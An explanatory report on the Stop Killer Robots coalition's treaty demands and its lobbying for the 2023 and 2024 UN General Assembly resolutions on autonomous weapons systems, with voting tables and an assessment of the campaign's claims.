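# Stop Killer Robots' lobbying at the First Committee of the UN General Assembly

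## The campaign, its treaty demand and the First Committee

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without a human choosing each target. The coalition wants states to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. It presses this demand in forums including the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security and gives every UN member one vote. In 2023 the committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons systems. Formal talks have run since 2014 in another forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, but have not produced a treaty.

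### The coalition

Representatives of seven organisations founded the campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Its first steering committee had nine members, including Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The campaign launched publicly in 2013. It now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

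Several leading members had already helped bring about weapons treaties. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign until 2021, chairs the coalitions that pushed for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Amnesty International, now on the steering committee, worked for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. The Women's International League no longer sits on the steering committee but still speaks at UN meetings as a member of the campaign. Its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, has reported on the First Committee since 2002.

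In 2025 the campaign became a Swiss association with its own secretariat in Geneva. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it also widened its mandate that year to include software that helps soldiers find targets and make decisions. A treaty on autonomous weapons systems remained its main aim.

### The treaty it wants

The founders of Stop Killer Robots called for a ban. In its current published policy, the campaign calls for two bans, plus rules for every autonomous weapons system that neither ban covers. Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation the two-tier approach.

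The proposed treaty would cover weapons that can strike for a period without further human approval after a person switches them on, and that use sensor processing to determine exactly what they hit, when and where. It would not cover a drone whose operator approves each attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* also excludes software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender or the United States' Project Maven. Even if states adopted the treaty unchanged, it would therefore leave out much of the military AI that alarms the public.

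One of the bans the campaign seeks would cover systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control, its standard for how far people must understand, limit and direct a weapon's use of force. Its examples include weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, weapons whose type of target could change mid-mission without human approval, systems that alter their own programming, and "black boxes" whose workings nobody can explain. Commanders must judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, and must tell civilians from military targets. The campaign argues that they have no basis for those judgements if they cannot predict what a weapon will do, or in what surroundings.

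It is harder to say how much control is enough. In a statement to online consultations on the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that "absolute human control is not required". It could hardly have argued otherwise, because if meaningful control required a human decision on every strike, all autonomous weapons systems would fail the test by definition and none would be left to regulate.

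The other ban would cover systems that target people, even where a human keeps control. The campaign bases this demand on digital dehumanisation, which it defines as a process that reduces humans to data and then uses the data to make decisions, or take actions, that harm them. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a sensor profile of a person does this literally, and the campaign holds that it degrades soldiers as much as civilians. The campaign's guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), adds the danger of biased data sets and prejudicial algorithms. Better data might reduce the bias, but it would not answer the objection that these weapons degrade people, and the ban would still cover a system that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

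Fewer governments have taken up this second ban. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General collected views on autonomous weapons. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, summarised 58 submissions from states and groups of states. Of these, 47 favoured some form of prohibition or regulation, 36 favoured a standard of human control, and only 12 mentioned a need to prohibit systems that target people.

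For all remaining systems, the treaty would impose positive obligations, meaning things states must do. Users would have to understand how the weapon works and the setting in which they plan to use it, and the treaty would limit where and for how long the weapon operates. The campaign prefers this mixture to a total ban because it covers more weapons. A ban alone would impose no new rules on the weapons it permitted. The campaign also expects clear rules to influence states that stay outside the treaty at first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends much the same structure, including the ban on targeting people.

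### The objections

Military powers mostly reply that existing law is sufficient. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to spare civilians and forbids indiscriminate attacks. States agree that it applies to autonomous weapons systems (Human Rights Watch, 2021) but disagree about whether it is enough. In the 2024 submissions, the United Kingdom saw "no gap" in the law, Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and Australia found no express rule that a weapon must be under human control. In the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), the law scholars Benjamin Perrin and Masoud Zamani call such states traditionalists. They write that Russia would leave the matter to Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which each state checks the legality of its own new weapons. The United States argues that no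 single level of human judgment fits every context.

The campaign answers that the existing rules presuppose a person who can apply them. It says that machines do not understand context or consequences, and that the rules on distinction and proportionality cannot be applied unless someone does. On this view, a treaty would protect existing law by specifying what compliance requires. Perrin and Zamani, who favour a treaty, add that without an agreed threshold for human control, each state in practice sets its own.

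This answer is good for the first ban but much weaker for the second, on weapons that target people. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so the second ban would add to the law, and the campaign has to justify it on ethical grounds.

Another objection is that nobody can say precisely what the treaty would cover. Perrin and Zamani report that states still disagree over "human control", "intervention" and even "lethality". The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" in its own policies because, it says, a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. The Future of Life Institute, which also advocates a treaty, gives the best-known reply in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). It says that states opened negotiations on the cluster munitions convention without a definition and left that until the end.

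That precedent shows that talks can begin, but not that "meaningful human control" is clear enough to put into law. Perrin and Zamani find a proposed substitute, "human approval", just as ambiguous. There is less disagreement about the weapons themselves than the argument suggests. The working description in the Geneva talks closely resembles the ICRC's, and both describe a system that selects and engages targets without human intervention.

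Supporters also say that autonomous weapons would be more precise and would save lives. The campaign points out that people once said similar things about landmines and cluster munitions. The comparison is loose, because those weapons cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, while supporters of autonomy promise weapons that are better at making such distinctions. The Future of Life Institute responds more directly, arguing that the better a system distinguishes between people, the more useful it would be for targeted killing and genocide.

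### Geneva and New York

The CCW, a treaty with 128 parties, deals with particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons systems under the treaty and must agree its results by consensus. The parties then decide the next step, also by consensus. They could, for example, continue discussions or give a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. At either stage, one state can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch (2025) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the most notable users of that power.

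In the most recent example, in November 2026, 98 countries voiced support for a treaty at a review conference of the convention, according to observers cited in ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that Russia still blocked formal negotiations. The parties will continue talking until 2028.

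In New York no single state can block a resolution, because a majority is enough to adopt it. The General Assembly's session opens in September, and after two weeks of general debate six committees divide the work. In the First Committee a state, usually with co-sponsors, puts forward a draft resolution. Any state may ask for a separate vote on one paragraph before the committee votes on the whole text. The plenary (the full Assembly) votes again, usually in December. Both bodies have the same members, but the count can change between the two votes. The first resolution on autonomous weapons systems won 164 votes in the committee in November 2023 and 152 in the plenary seven weeks later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

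First Committee resolutions are not binding, even on the states that vote for them. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee* argues that they still matter because they can signal standards of behaviour and show which subjects are ready for negotiation. They also put governments on record, including those that obstruct progress.

The campaign had threatened to leave the Geneva talks years before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject. Human Rights Watch (2019), speaking for the coalition at a CCW consultation, warned that states keen on a treaty would "move down another path" if the talks led nowhere. Two years later, the campaign's *Momentum towards a new legal framework* called the coming review conference the convention's "final chance". The conference did not agree to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2022) then explained why it thought a treaty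 was unlikely to come from the CCW: its members had no common purpose or deadlines, they decided by consensus, and the forum's inclusiveness was under threat.

The Assembly was also attractive because it includes every UN member, 66 of which were outside the CCW by the Future of Life Institute's count. It can take up human rights, policing and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, whereas the CCW is confined to the law of armed conflict. States still dispute which forum should lead. An Assembly majority can outvote Russia or the United States but cannot oblige either to comply.

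Reaching Critical Will values the First Committee but criticises how it works. It says that delegates mostly repeat the line from their capitals and that positions have hardened over the years. It calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on repetitive, redundant texts year after year. The Assembly adopts 40 to 50 disarmament resolutions annually, so another on autonomous weapons is not a major event in itself, even if it passes by a large majority. For the campaign, much depends on whether each year's resolution calls on states to do more than the last.

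### How the campaign lobbies

Campaigners have no vote in either forum, and much of their work is speaking to the diplomats who do. Ten member organisations spoke at the Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, including Amnesty International, Article 36, Human Rights Watch and the Women's International League, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. The campaign sponsored 19 people from countries including Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Colombia to attend.

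Stop Killer Robots also writes short briefing papers. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) covers the year's remaining meetings, including the First Committee, and sets out what the campaign wants diplomats to support at each.

Side events, held alongside official meetings, give campaigners more time than a floor statement does. During the First Committee's session in October 2025, the campaign co-hosted one with Austria, which also tabled that year's resolution. The speakers came from the ICRC, Privacy International and the Austrian foreign ministry. Because the campaign and Austria were in effect working as partners, it is difficult to tell which of them influenced another country's vote.

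The campaign also lobbies outside New York, because delegates may be following instructions from their capitals. In 2025 it persuaded 41 parliamentarians in eight countries to sign a pledge of support, which more than 150 have now signed. Its public petition has passed 20,000 signatures, not many for a coalition of this size. Some of its publicity is theatrical. The campaign had a robot at the United Nations in October 2019, and when the First Committee approved the first resolution in 2023, the campaign announced that 164 states had voted "against the machine".

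### Counting supporters

The campaign also tracks what governments say, through a team called Automated Decision Research. The team has operated publicly since 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots. It sorts states into three groups: those that support negotiating a legally binding instrument (a treaty or a protocol to an existing treaty), those that do not, and those that have not yet declared a position.

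In its 2024 overview, the team classified governments by what they had said about negotiating binding rules; general sympathy was not enough. Sweden endorsed the two-tier approach but wanted more thought about the form of regulation, and the team listed it as undeclared. Canada received the same label after granting that a binding instrument was one option. So did Serbia, which had written that autonomous weapons should be prohibited, or else restricted and monitored. Perrin and Zamani also drew on Serbia's submission, but they placed the country among the states that want a treaty banning the weapons outright.

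Lists of supporting states can include those whose support is conditional. The Future of Life Institute listed China as a supporter in August 2024, although China had said it would back negotiations on a ban on fully autonomous weapons "if and when conditions are ripe". The institute refers its readers to Automated Decision Research for states' current positions.

The campaign's total stood at 130 supporting states in August 2026. It had barely changed since April 2025, when the team counted 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025). These totals do not show whether states' support has become stronger or weaker.

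The number of yes votes on a resolution doesn't measure support for a treaty, because a state can vote for a text that asks for a report or further talks and still oppose a treaty. In December 2025, 164 states voted for the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons systems, 34 more than the campaign's later total of treaty supporters. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea are all on record against negotiating a treaty, yet none of them voted no or abstained when the plenary adopted the first resolution. China and Türkiye abstained, although the Future of Life Institute lists both as treaty supporters. The State of Palestine supports a treaty but has no vote in the Assembly.

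By September 2026, a smaller number of states, just over 70, had accepted the GGE's rolling text (its evolving draft of elements for an instrument) as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

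## The first resolution, 78/241, in 2023

The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons systems grew out of a joint statement by 70 states at the First Committee a year earlier. Austria coordinated the statement, and Alexander Kmentt, the head of disarmament at its foreign ministry, delivered it on 21 October 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), this was the first joint statement on the subject in the Assembly, and the group was the largest cross-regional one to speak in any UN discussion of it.

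### The 2022 joint statement

The 70 governments said autonomy in weapons raised serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns. They wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits" where appropriate and necessary, but did not ask for a treaty. They also noted growing agreement in Geneva on prohibiting systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. That prohibition is weaker than either of the campaign's two bans, because humanitarian law already forbids armed forces to use weapons that cannot comply with it.

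The joint statement was deliberately vague so that it would appeal widely, as Article 36, a founding member of the campaign, explained in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022). It did not specify whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument or whether the CCW was the only way forward. Argentina and Costa Rica, which want a treaty, could therefore sign alongside the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea, which do not.

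Campaigners lobbied individual governments. UNA-UK's *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* describes how the group, a British association that supports the UN, and its campaign colleagues urged the United Kingdom to sign. The UK did sign, but so did its closest ally, and the British government may have needed little persuading. Stop Killer Robots (2022) had also addressed the committee on 13 October, telling delegates that it sought a new international legal framework.

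In 2022, Article 36 hoped states would use the 2023 CCW discussions to refine the key elements of a treaty and would build on that work at meetings outside the CCW. It also wanted them to choose in 2023 between a free-standing negotiation and one with a UN mandate, but they chose neither.

### The conferences and the October appeal

Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on 23 and 24 February 2023. In its outcome, the Belén Communiqué, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument (UNA-UK, 2023). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* rated the communiqué significantly stronger than two other joint statements from the same few weeks, including a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI proposed by the United States.

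The campaign played a much larger part in the Caribbean conference, held in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM, 2023) named Stop Killer Robots as one of four organisers. The others were CARICOM's crime and security agency, the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign.

Governments negotiated and adopted the resulting declaration, but it matches the campaign's policy unusually closely. It commits them to work towards a treaty with both of the campaign's bans, including the less popular one, on systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) then asked states to "promote, co-sponsor and vote" for a resolution at the Assembly.

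Five CARICOM members later co-sponsored the resolution: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, and Trinidad and Tobago. None had been among the first 11 sponsors, whom the campaign listed in late September. The timing suggests that the conference helped, but the number of sponsors rose to 43 over the same weeks, and more than half of the new ones were European.

On 5 October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, jointly appealed to states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Guterres had first proposed that date in July, in his policy paper New Agenda for Peace, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists the appeal among the year's achievements but describes no role for the campaign in bringing it about. The 70 governments had encouraged Guterres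 in 2022 by asking him to stay engaged, but they wanted him to press for progress in Geneva and did not mention a treaty.

### Lobbying for the draft

Austria tabled the draft, numbered L.56, with 42 co-sponsors. A cross-regional group of states had developed the text through consultations in Geneva and New York, beginning in Geneva on 20 September.

Stop Killer Robots asked governments to vote for the resolution. Its lobbying brief, *5 Reasons why a resolution at the UNGA is vital for progress* (2023), acknowledged that the draft would only ask the Secretary-General to gather views. The brief pointed to the Assembly's wider membership and remit, and presented the resolution as an answer to Guterres's call for a treaty, a complement to the CCW's work and a signal of urgency. The campaign hoped states would use their replies to suggest routes to negotiations.

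The public campaign, "Vote Against the Machine", included street actions in Johannesburg, Oslo and Paris and light projections in New York. The less visible lobbying was probably more important. Stop Killer Robots says it contacted diplomats and officials of 171 states and worked closely with the co-sponsors to secure votes.

It also says that the 164 votes in the committee came "as a result of" campaigners' combined efforts, which is more than the evidence can support. The campaign approached almost every UN member, so there are hardly any unlobbied states to compare with the rest. Many states were also fairly likely to vote yes anyway. Of the 70 states behind the 2022 statement, 67 voted for the resolution, parts of which repeat that statement almost word for word. Lobbying could have made more of a difference to the other 97 yes votes, though some of those states, such as Egypt and Pakistan,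 already wanted new rules.

### What the Assembly agreed

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is less than two pages long. In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems. It expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also acknowledges that new technologies could sometimes help protect civilians, and mentions the conferences in Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago and meetings in the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

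In the four operative paragraphs that follow, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address the problem, "in particular through" the GGE, so the Geneva group keeps its leading role. It asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report to the next session. It also asks him to invite the views of civil society, the ICRC, scientists and industry, and to include them in an annex. Finally, it puts lethal autonomous weapons systems on the provisional agenda for 2024.

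In the resolution, the Assembly does not call for negotiations, propose a prohibition or mention meaningful human control. It recognises Guterres's New Agenda for Peace but does not repeat his 2026 deadline. The resolution is in one respect weaker than the 2022 statement, whose signatories did mention agreed rules and limits. The campaign gained a formal chance to submit its views and a guaranteed place for the subject on the following year's agenda.

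### The votes

The committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Before that, the committee held separate votes on 11 paragraphs. The table lists the votes for, votes against and abstentions, taken from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023).

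| Subject of the paragraph | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| International law applies | 148-1-12 | 139-1-12 |
| Serious challenges and concerns | 151-0-11 | 139-0-12 |
| Arms race, conflict and proliferation | 149-1-13 | 137-1-14 |
| Human Rights Council resolution | 148-5-8 | 137-5-9 |
| International and regional conferences | 147-4-11 | 136-4-12 |
| Contributions of civil society and others | 152-0-12 | 140-0-13 |
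| New Agenda for Peace | 152-0-13 | 138-0-14 |
| Urgent need for action, especially in the GGE | 154-0-12 | 140-0-13 |
| Secretary-General's report | 150-0-16 | 139-0-14 |
| Views of civil society and others | 152-3-9 | 139-3-10 |
| Agenda item for 2024 | 154-3-9 | 140-3-10 |
| Whole resolution | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |

Every paragraph passed easily. Each received fewer yes votes than the resolution as a whole, mainly because fewer states took part. Between 161 and 166 states voted on each paragraph, compared with 177 on the whole resolution.

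A small group of states objected to different parts of the resolution. India alone voted against affirming that international law applies, and against the paragraph on an arms race. Belarus, Mali and Russia opposed inviting civil society's views and putting the subject on the next agenda, the two provisions most useful to campaigners. North Korea and India joined those three in opposing a reference to a Human Rights Council resolution.

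No state voted against the paragraph requesting the report, but it drew the most abstentions, with 16. The First Committee's report to the General Assembly lists Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa among the abstainers, although all four supported the resolution as a whole. South Africa explained that CCW members had already made their views known and that it expected the requested report to be expensive.

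None of the 11 votes measured support for a treaty, because no paragraph proposed one. The speeches are more informative. According to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the United States welcomed the resolution but said the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and rejected any parallel process that would weaken the GGE. South Korea also voted yes, but warned against "an arbitrary deadline". Egypt voted yes because it wanted fully autonomous weapons banned and thought the UN was the best place to develop the rules.

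Most of the critics defended the CCW. Russia said the text would undermine the Geneva talks, India objected to duplicated work, and Israel opposed a parallel forum. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), China said the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Türkiye abstained. It considered weapons without meaningful human control undesirable and contrary to humanitarian law, but thought existing law should be enough to deal with them.

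The plenary adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It received 12 fewer yes votes than in committee, mostly because some earlier supporters did not vote. The state-by-state record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows 26 members not voting, up from 16 in the committee. Thirteen of the 26 had voted yes in November, including three co-sponsors (the Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone). Only Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, while the Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had missed the first vote, voted yes. Niger switched from no to abstention, leaving Belarus, India, Mali and Russia opposed. The other eight abstainers had also abstained in committee.

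### How campaigners judged it

After the committee vote, Stop Killer Robots called the resolution a step forward that "does not go far enough to call for negotiations", but said that it built confidence and signalled a need for urgent political action (*164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). This was a fair description of the text, but the headline was less accurate, because several of the 164 governments did not object to autonomous weapons as long as existing law governed them.

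After the plenary vote, Mary Wareham, arms advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, took the wide support as a sign that governments were ready to act and urged them to move to a treaty without delay. But at least one supporter, the United States, had voted yes while saying that it did not want treaty negotiations yet. By March 2024 Stop Killer Robots counted 117 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 47 fewer than had voted for the resolution in the committee.

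On 17 November, between the First Committee and General Assembly votes, the CCW's members agreed in Geneva that the GGE would meet for up to 20 days across 2024 and 2025 to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this was still not a mandate to negotiate.

### The Secretary-General's report

Guterres released an advance copy of the report, A/79/88, on 6 August 2024. Stop Killer Robots had sent in its own submission, as the resolution allowed. It also had Automated Decision Research analyse the governments' submissions, and published the main findings in *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report* (2024).

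The researchers knew of 91 submissions at that point and analysed 58 of them. Of those 58, 47 favoured some form of prohibition or regulation, and 35 clearly supported negotiating a legally binding instrument. At least 12 therefore favoured rules without clearly supporting treaty negotiations.

The 35 submissions do not represent 35 states, because bodies such as the European Union and CARICOM count once each, however many members they have, and a government could appear both on its own and through a group. Only 49 states replied individually, about a quarter of the UN's membership. States that replied may well have cared more about the subject than those that did not, so the result is a poor guide to what the other members thought.

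The campaign's summary also highlighted a conference that Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024. By August, 32 states had endorsed the chair's summary of that meeting, which called for "clear prohibitions and regulations" and described the targeting of people as a very pressing ethical issue. Governments seemed less willing to ask for a ban on the practice, as only 12 of the submissions to Guterres mentioned a need for one.

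The Assembly had asked Guterres to report the full range of views, and the United States had wanted a pragmatic account of where consensus was possible. He went further, concluding that "time is running out" for preventive action and again calling for a treaty by 2026.

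## The 2024 resolution and the New York consultations

Stop Killer Robots wanted the Assembly's 2024 resolution to launch treaty negotiations. Resolution 79/62, which Austria again introduced, provided for two days of informal talks in New York instead.

When Stop Killer Robots addressed the First Committee in October 2024, the draft resolution already offered only consultations. The campaign told delegates that new law was "more urgent than ever", citing Israel's reported use of military AI in Gaza, but still asked them to vote for the draft, which it called "a positive step forward". Supporters reused the previous year's slogan, "Vote Against the Machine", for street actions from Buenos Aires to Soweto, and staff of SGI (Soka Gakkai International) took part from London and Tokyo.

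### What the Assembly agreed

In the resolution, the General Assembly decided to hold "open informal consultations" on the Secretary-General's report in 2025. They were to take place "in full complementarity with" the GGE and support its mandate. Several other paragraphs protect the Geneva group's position. The Assembly encouraged all UN members to take part in the GGE, as observers if necessary, and to join the CCW. It called on the group to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025, and invited its chair to brief the New York meeting. It did not request a report or recommendations from the consultations, so delegates could discuss a treaty there but had no way to move towards one.

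Campaigners made some gains. The Assembly opened the talks to the "full participation" of civil society and let them cover subjects that the GGE had not discussed in detail. It also noted Guterres's "repeated calls" for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, which it had not mentioned in 2023. But it did not endorse those calls, and it again left out his 2026 deadline. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, Austria's representative described the draft as a reaction to the Secretary-General's report "and its recommendations", but it was a cautious reaction, since his main recommendation was a treaty.

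After the committee vote, Stop Killer Robots called the resolution a "small step forward" in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and said it was "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect most countries' desire for negotiations. Ten days later, the campaign told the CCW's members in Geneva that the same resolution was "a welcome response" to Guterres's appeal (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). It probably changed its tone because the Geneva audience included governments that had opposed any talks in New York.

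### Who weakened the draft

The campaign said "a small number of highly-militarised states" had demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. It did not name the states or say which passages they had removed.

Other campaigners were more specific. Human Rights Watch (2024) said the resolution contained no negotiating mandate because a few states, "notably the United States", had vigorously opposed one. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) attributed the two-day limit to "a concerted push" by states that did not want discussions outside the CCW. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom blamed most of the nuclear-armed states, and in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 6* (2024) sarcastically accused France, the United Kingdom and the United States of "watering down and undermining" the text.

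These three organisations all belong to the campaign, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who delivered the 2022 joint statement and played a leading part in the resolution, is a better source. He regretted that the final text authorised only two days of consultations and lacked a more explicit focus on regulation, according to *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024). Klare does not report him blaming any country.

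The planned consultations seem to have shrunk at least once during drafting. On 26 October, Acheson (2024) wrote in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 4* that the resolution would set up four days of consultations and was already "less robust than earlier drafts". Austria had submitted its draft nine days earlier, and Reaching Critical Will's record of the session lists no revised version. Either the sponsors changed the number of days orally or Acheson was relying on an older text.

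None of these accounts quotes an earlier draft. Together they are good evidence that opponents shortened the talks and weakened the language on regulation, and reasonable evidence that the United States was one of those opponents. They do not show that Austria ever proposed a mandate to negotiate. American opposition may have kept such a mandate out from the beginning.

The campaign's explanation also leaves out the hesitation of friendlier governments. The campaign counted more than 120 of the UN's 193 member states in favour of negotiations, but Article 36 acknowledged that states ranged "from the cautious to the extremely resistant" about taking discussions outside the CCW. Many governments evidently wanted a treaty but were not ready to pursue one elsewhere.

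### Fewer sponsors

Austria had 42 co-sponsors for its draft resolution in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024) lists 15 states that submitted the draft with Austria, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, and 12 that joined later. Stop Killer Robots' list is one state shorter because it omits Paraguay.

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands appeared on the campaign's 2023 list but not on this one. The Netherlands was chairing the GGE, which may explain its absence but not Germany's or Italy's. Of the five Caribbean countries that co-sponsored the first resolution after the Port of Spain conference, only Antigua and Barbuda and Trinidad and Tobago did so again.

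All the governments named here that did not sponsor the resolution still voted for it in the plenary. Sponsoring a resolution means defending it, and fewer governments were prepared to do that in 2024, even though the text asked for little.

### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it both times.

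Russia and Israel had asked for votes, and the committee held 19 votes on individual paragraphs, up from 11 the year before. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions recorded by Reaching Critical Will.

| Subject of the paragraph | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the 2023 resolution | 146-1-9 | 148-1-9 |
| International law applies | 142-1-11 | 145-1-10 |
| Serious challenges and concerns | 146-0-10 | 149-0-9 |
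| Arms race, conflict and proliferation | 144-1-11 | 145-1-11 |
| Human Rights Council resolution | 146-2-7 | 148-2-7 |
| International and regional conferences | 147-5-5 | 149-5-4 |
| Contributions of civil society and others | 145-0-11 | 148-0-11 |
| New Agenda for Peace | 145-0-11 | 148-0-11 |
| Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | 138-1-20 |
| Inclusive discussion and the Assembly's role | 147-0-9 | 151-0-9 |
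| Secretary-General's report | 143-1-12 | 146-1-12 |
| States' submissions and the need for urgency | 145-0-9 | 150-0-9 |
| Comprehensive and inclusive approach | 148-0-8 | 152-0-9 |
| Decision to hold consultations | 133-3-19 | 136-2-20 |
| Briefing by the GGE's chair | 134-3-18 | 138-2-19 |
| Two days in New York, open to all | 131-4-20 | 134-3-21 |
| Secretary-General's support for the talks | 135-3-18 | 135-2-19 |
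| Timing after a GGE meeting | 134-3-18 | 137-2-19 |
| Agenda item for 2025 | 144-2-9 | 150-2-8 |
| Whole resolution | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 |

Six paragraphs received fewer than 140 yes votes at both stages. Five of them set up the consultations, and the other noted Guterres's calls for a treaty. Paragraphs expressing general concern received more yes votes. In the committee, 24 states voted against or abstained on the paragraph about two days of consultations in New York, but only 16 did so on the whole resolution. At least eight governments therefore had reservations about the new forum that did not show in the vote on the whole resolution.

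The Assembly came closest to voting on a treaty when it voted on the paragraph about Guterres's calls, but that paragraph only recorded that he had made them. A government could agree that he had and still reject his proposal.

India, which had voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second. It was the only country to oppose the paragraph on international law, because it thought human rights law and international criminal law were outside the committee's scope. South Korea abstained on that paragraph but voted for the whole resolution in the plenary.

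The other plenary abstainers were China, Estonia, Fiji, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states had voted in the committee to affirm that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, so they must have objected to something else. Article 36 suggests that the geographical pattern of abstentions may reflect concern about armed conflict and a wish to keep military options open. That is plausible, since Ukraine was fighting Russia and the other five are nearby members of NATO.

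France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted yes. If campaigners are right that these states weakened the draft, the yes votes include those of its most effective critics.

### A "record" number of votes

Human Rights Watch called the plenary result a record and evidence of "wide and growing" support. The 166 yes votes were a record, but there had been only one earlier resolution on the subject, which received 152.

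However, the number of states that did not vote fell from 26 to 9. Support as a share of all votes, including abstentions, slipped from 91% (152 of 167) to 90% (166 of 184).

According to the UN General Assembly's state-by-state voting record, only four of the governments that had voted no or abstained in the 2023 plenary voted yes in 2024: Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates. The rest of the increase in yes votes came from states that had missed the 2023 vote, including three of that year's co-sponsors.

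Eight countries that had neither opposed nor abstained in the 2023 plenary abstained in 2024: Ukraine, Poland, Romania, the three Baltic states, Fiji and Nicaragua. North Korea went from abstaining to voting against.

The committee votes allow a fairer comparison because 177 states voted in both years. Support fell slightly, from 164 to 161, which suggests that it was broad and roughly stable.

### Geneva or New York

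Much of the opposition concerned where states should hold talks. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia accused the sponsors of trying to start a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". It said the GGE brought together all the key states developing the technology and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It argued that talks elsewhere would add nothing and could undermine the group's efforts to find consensus, and that non-members could already attend in Geneva.

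India made a milder version of the case, saying that the GGE was already dealing with the full range of concerns and that parallel processes duplicated effort and resources (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024).

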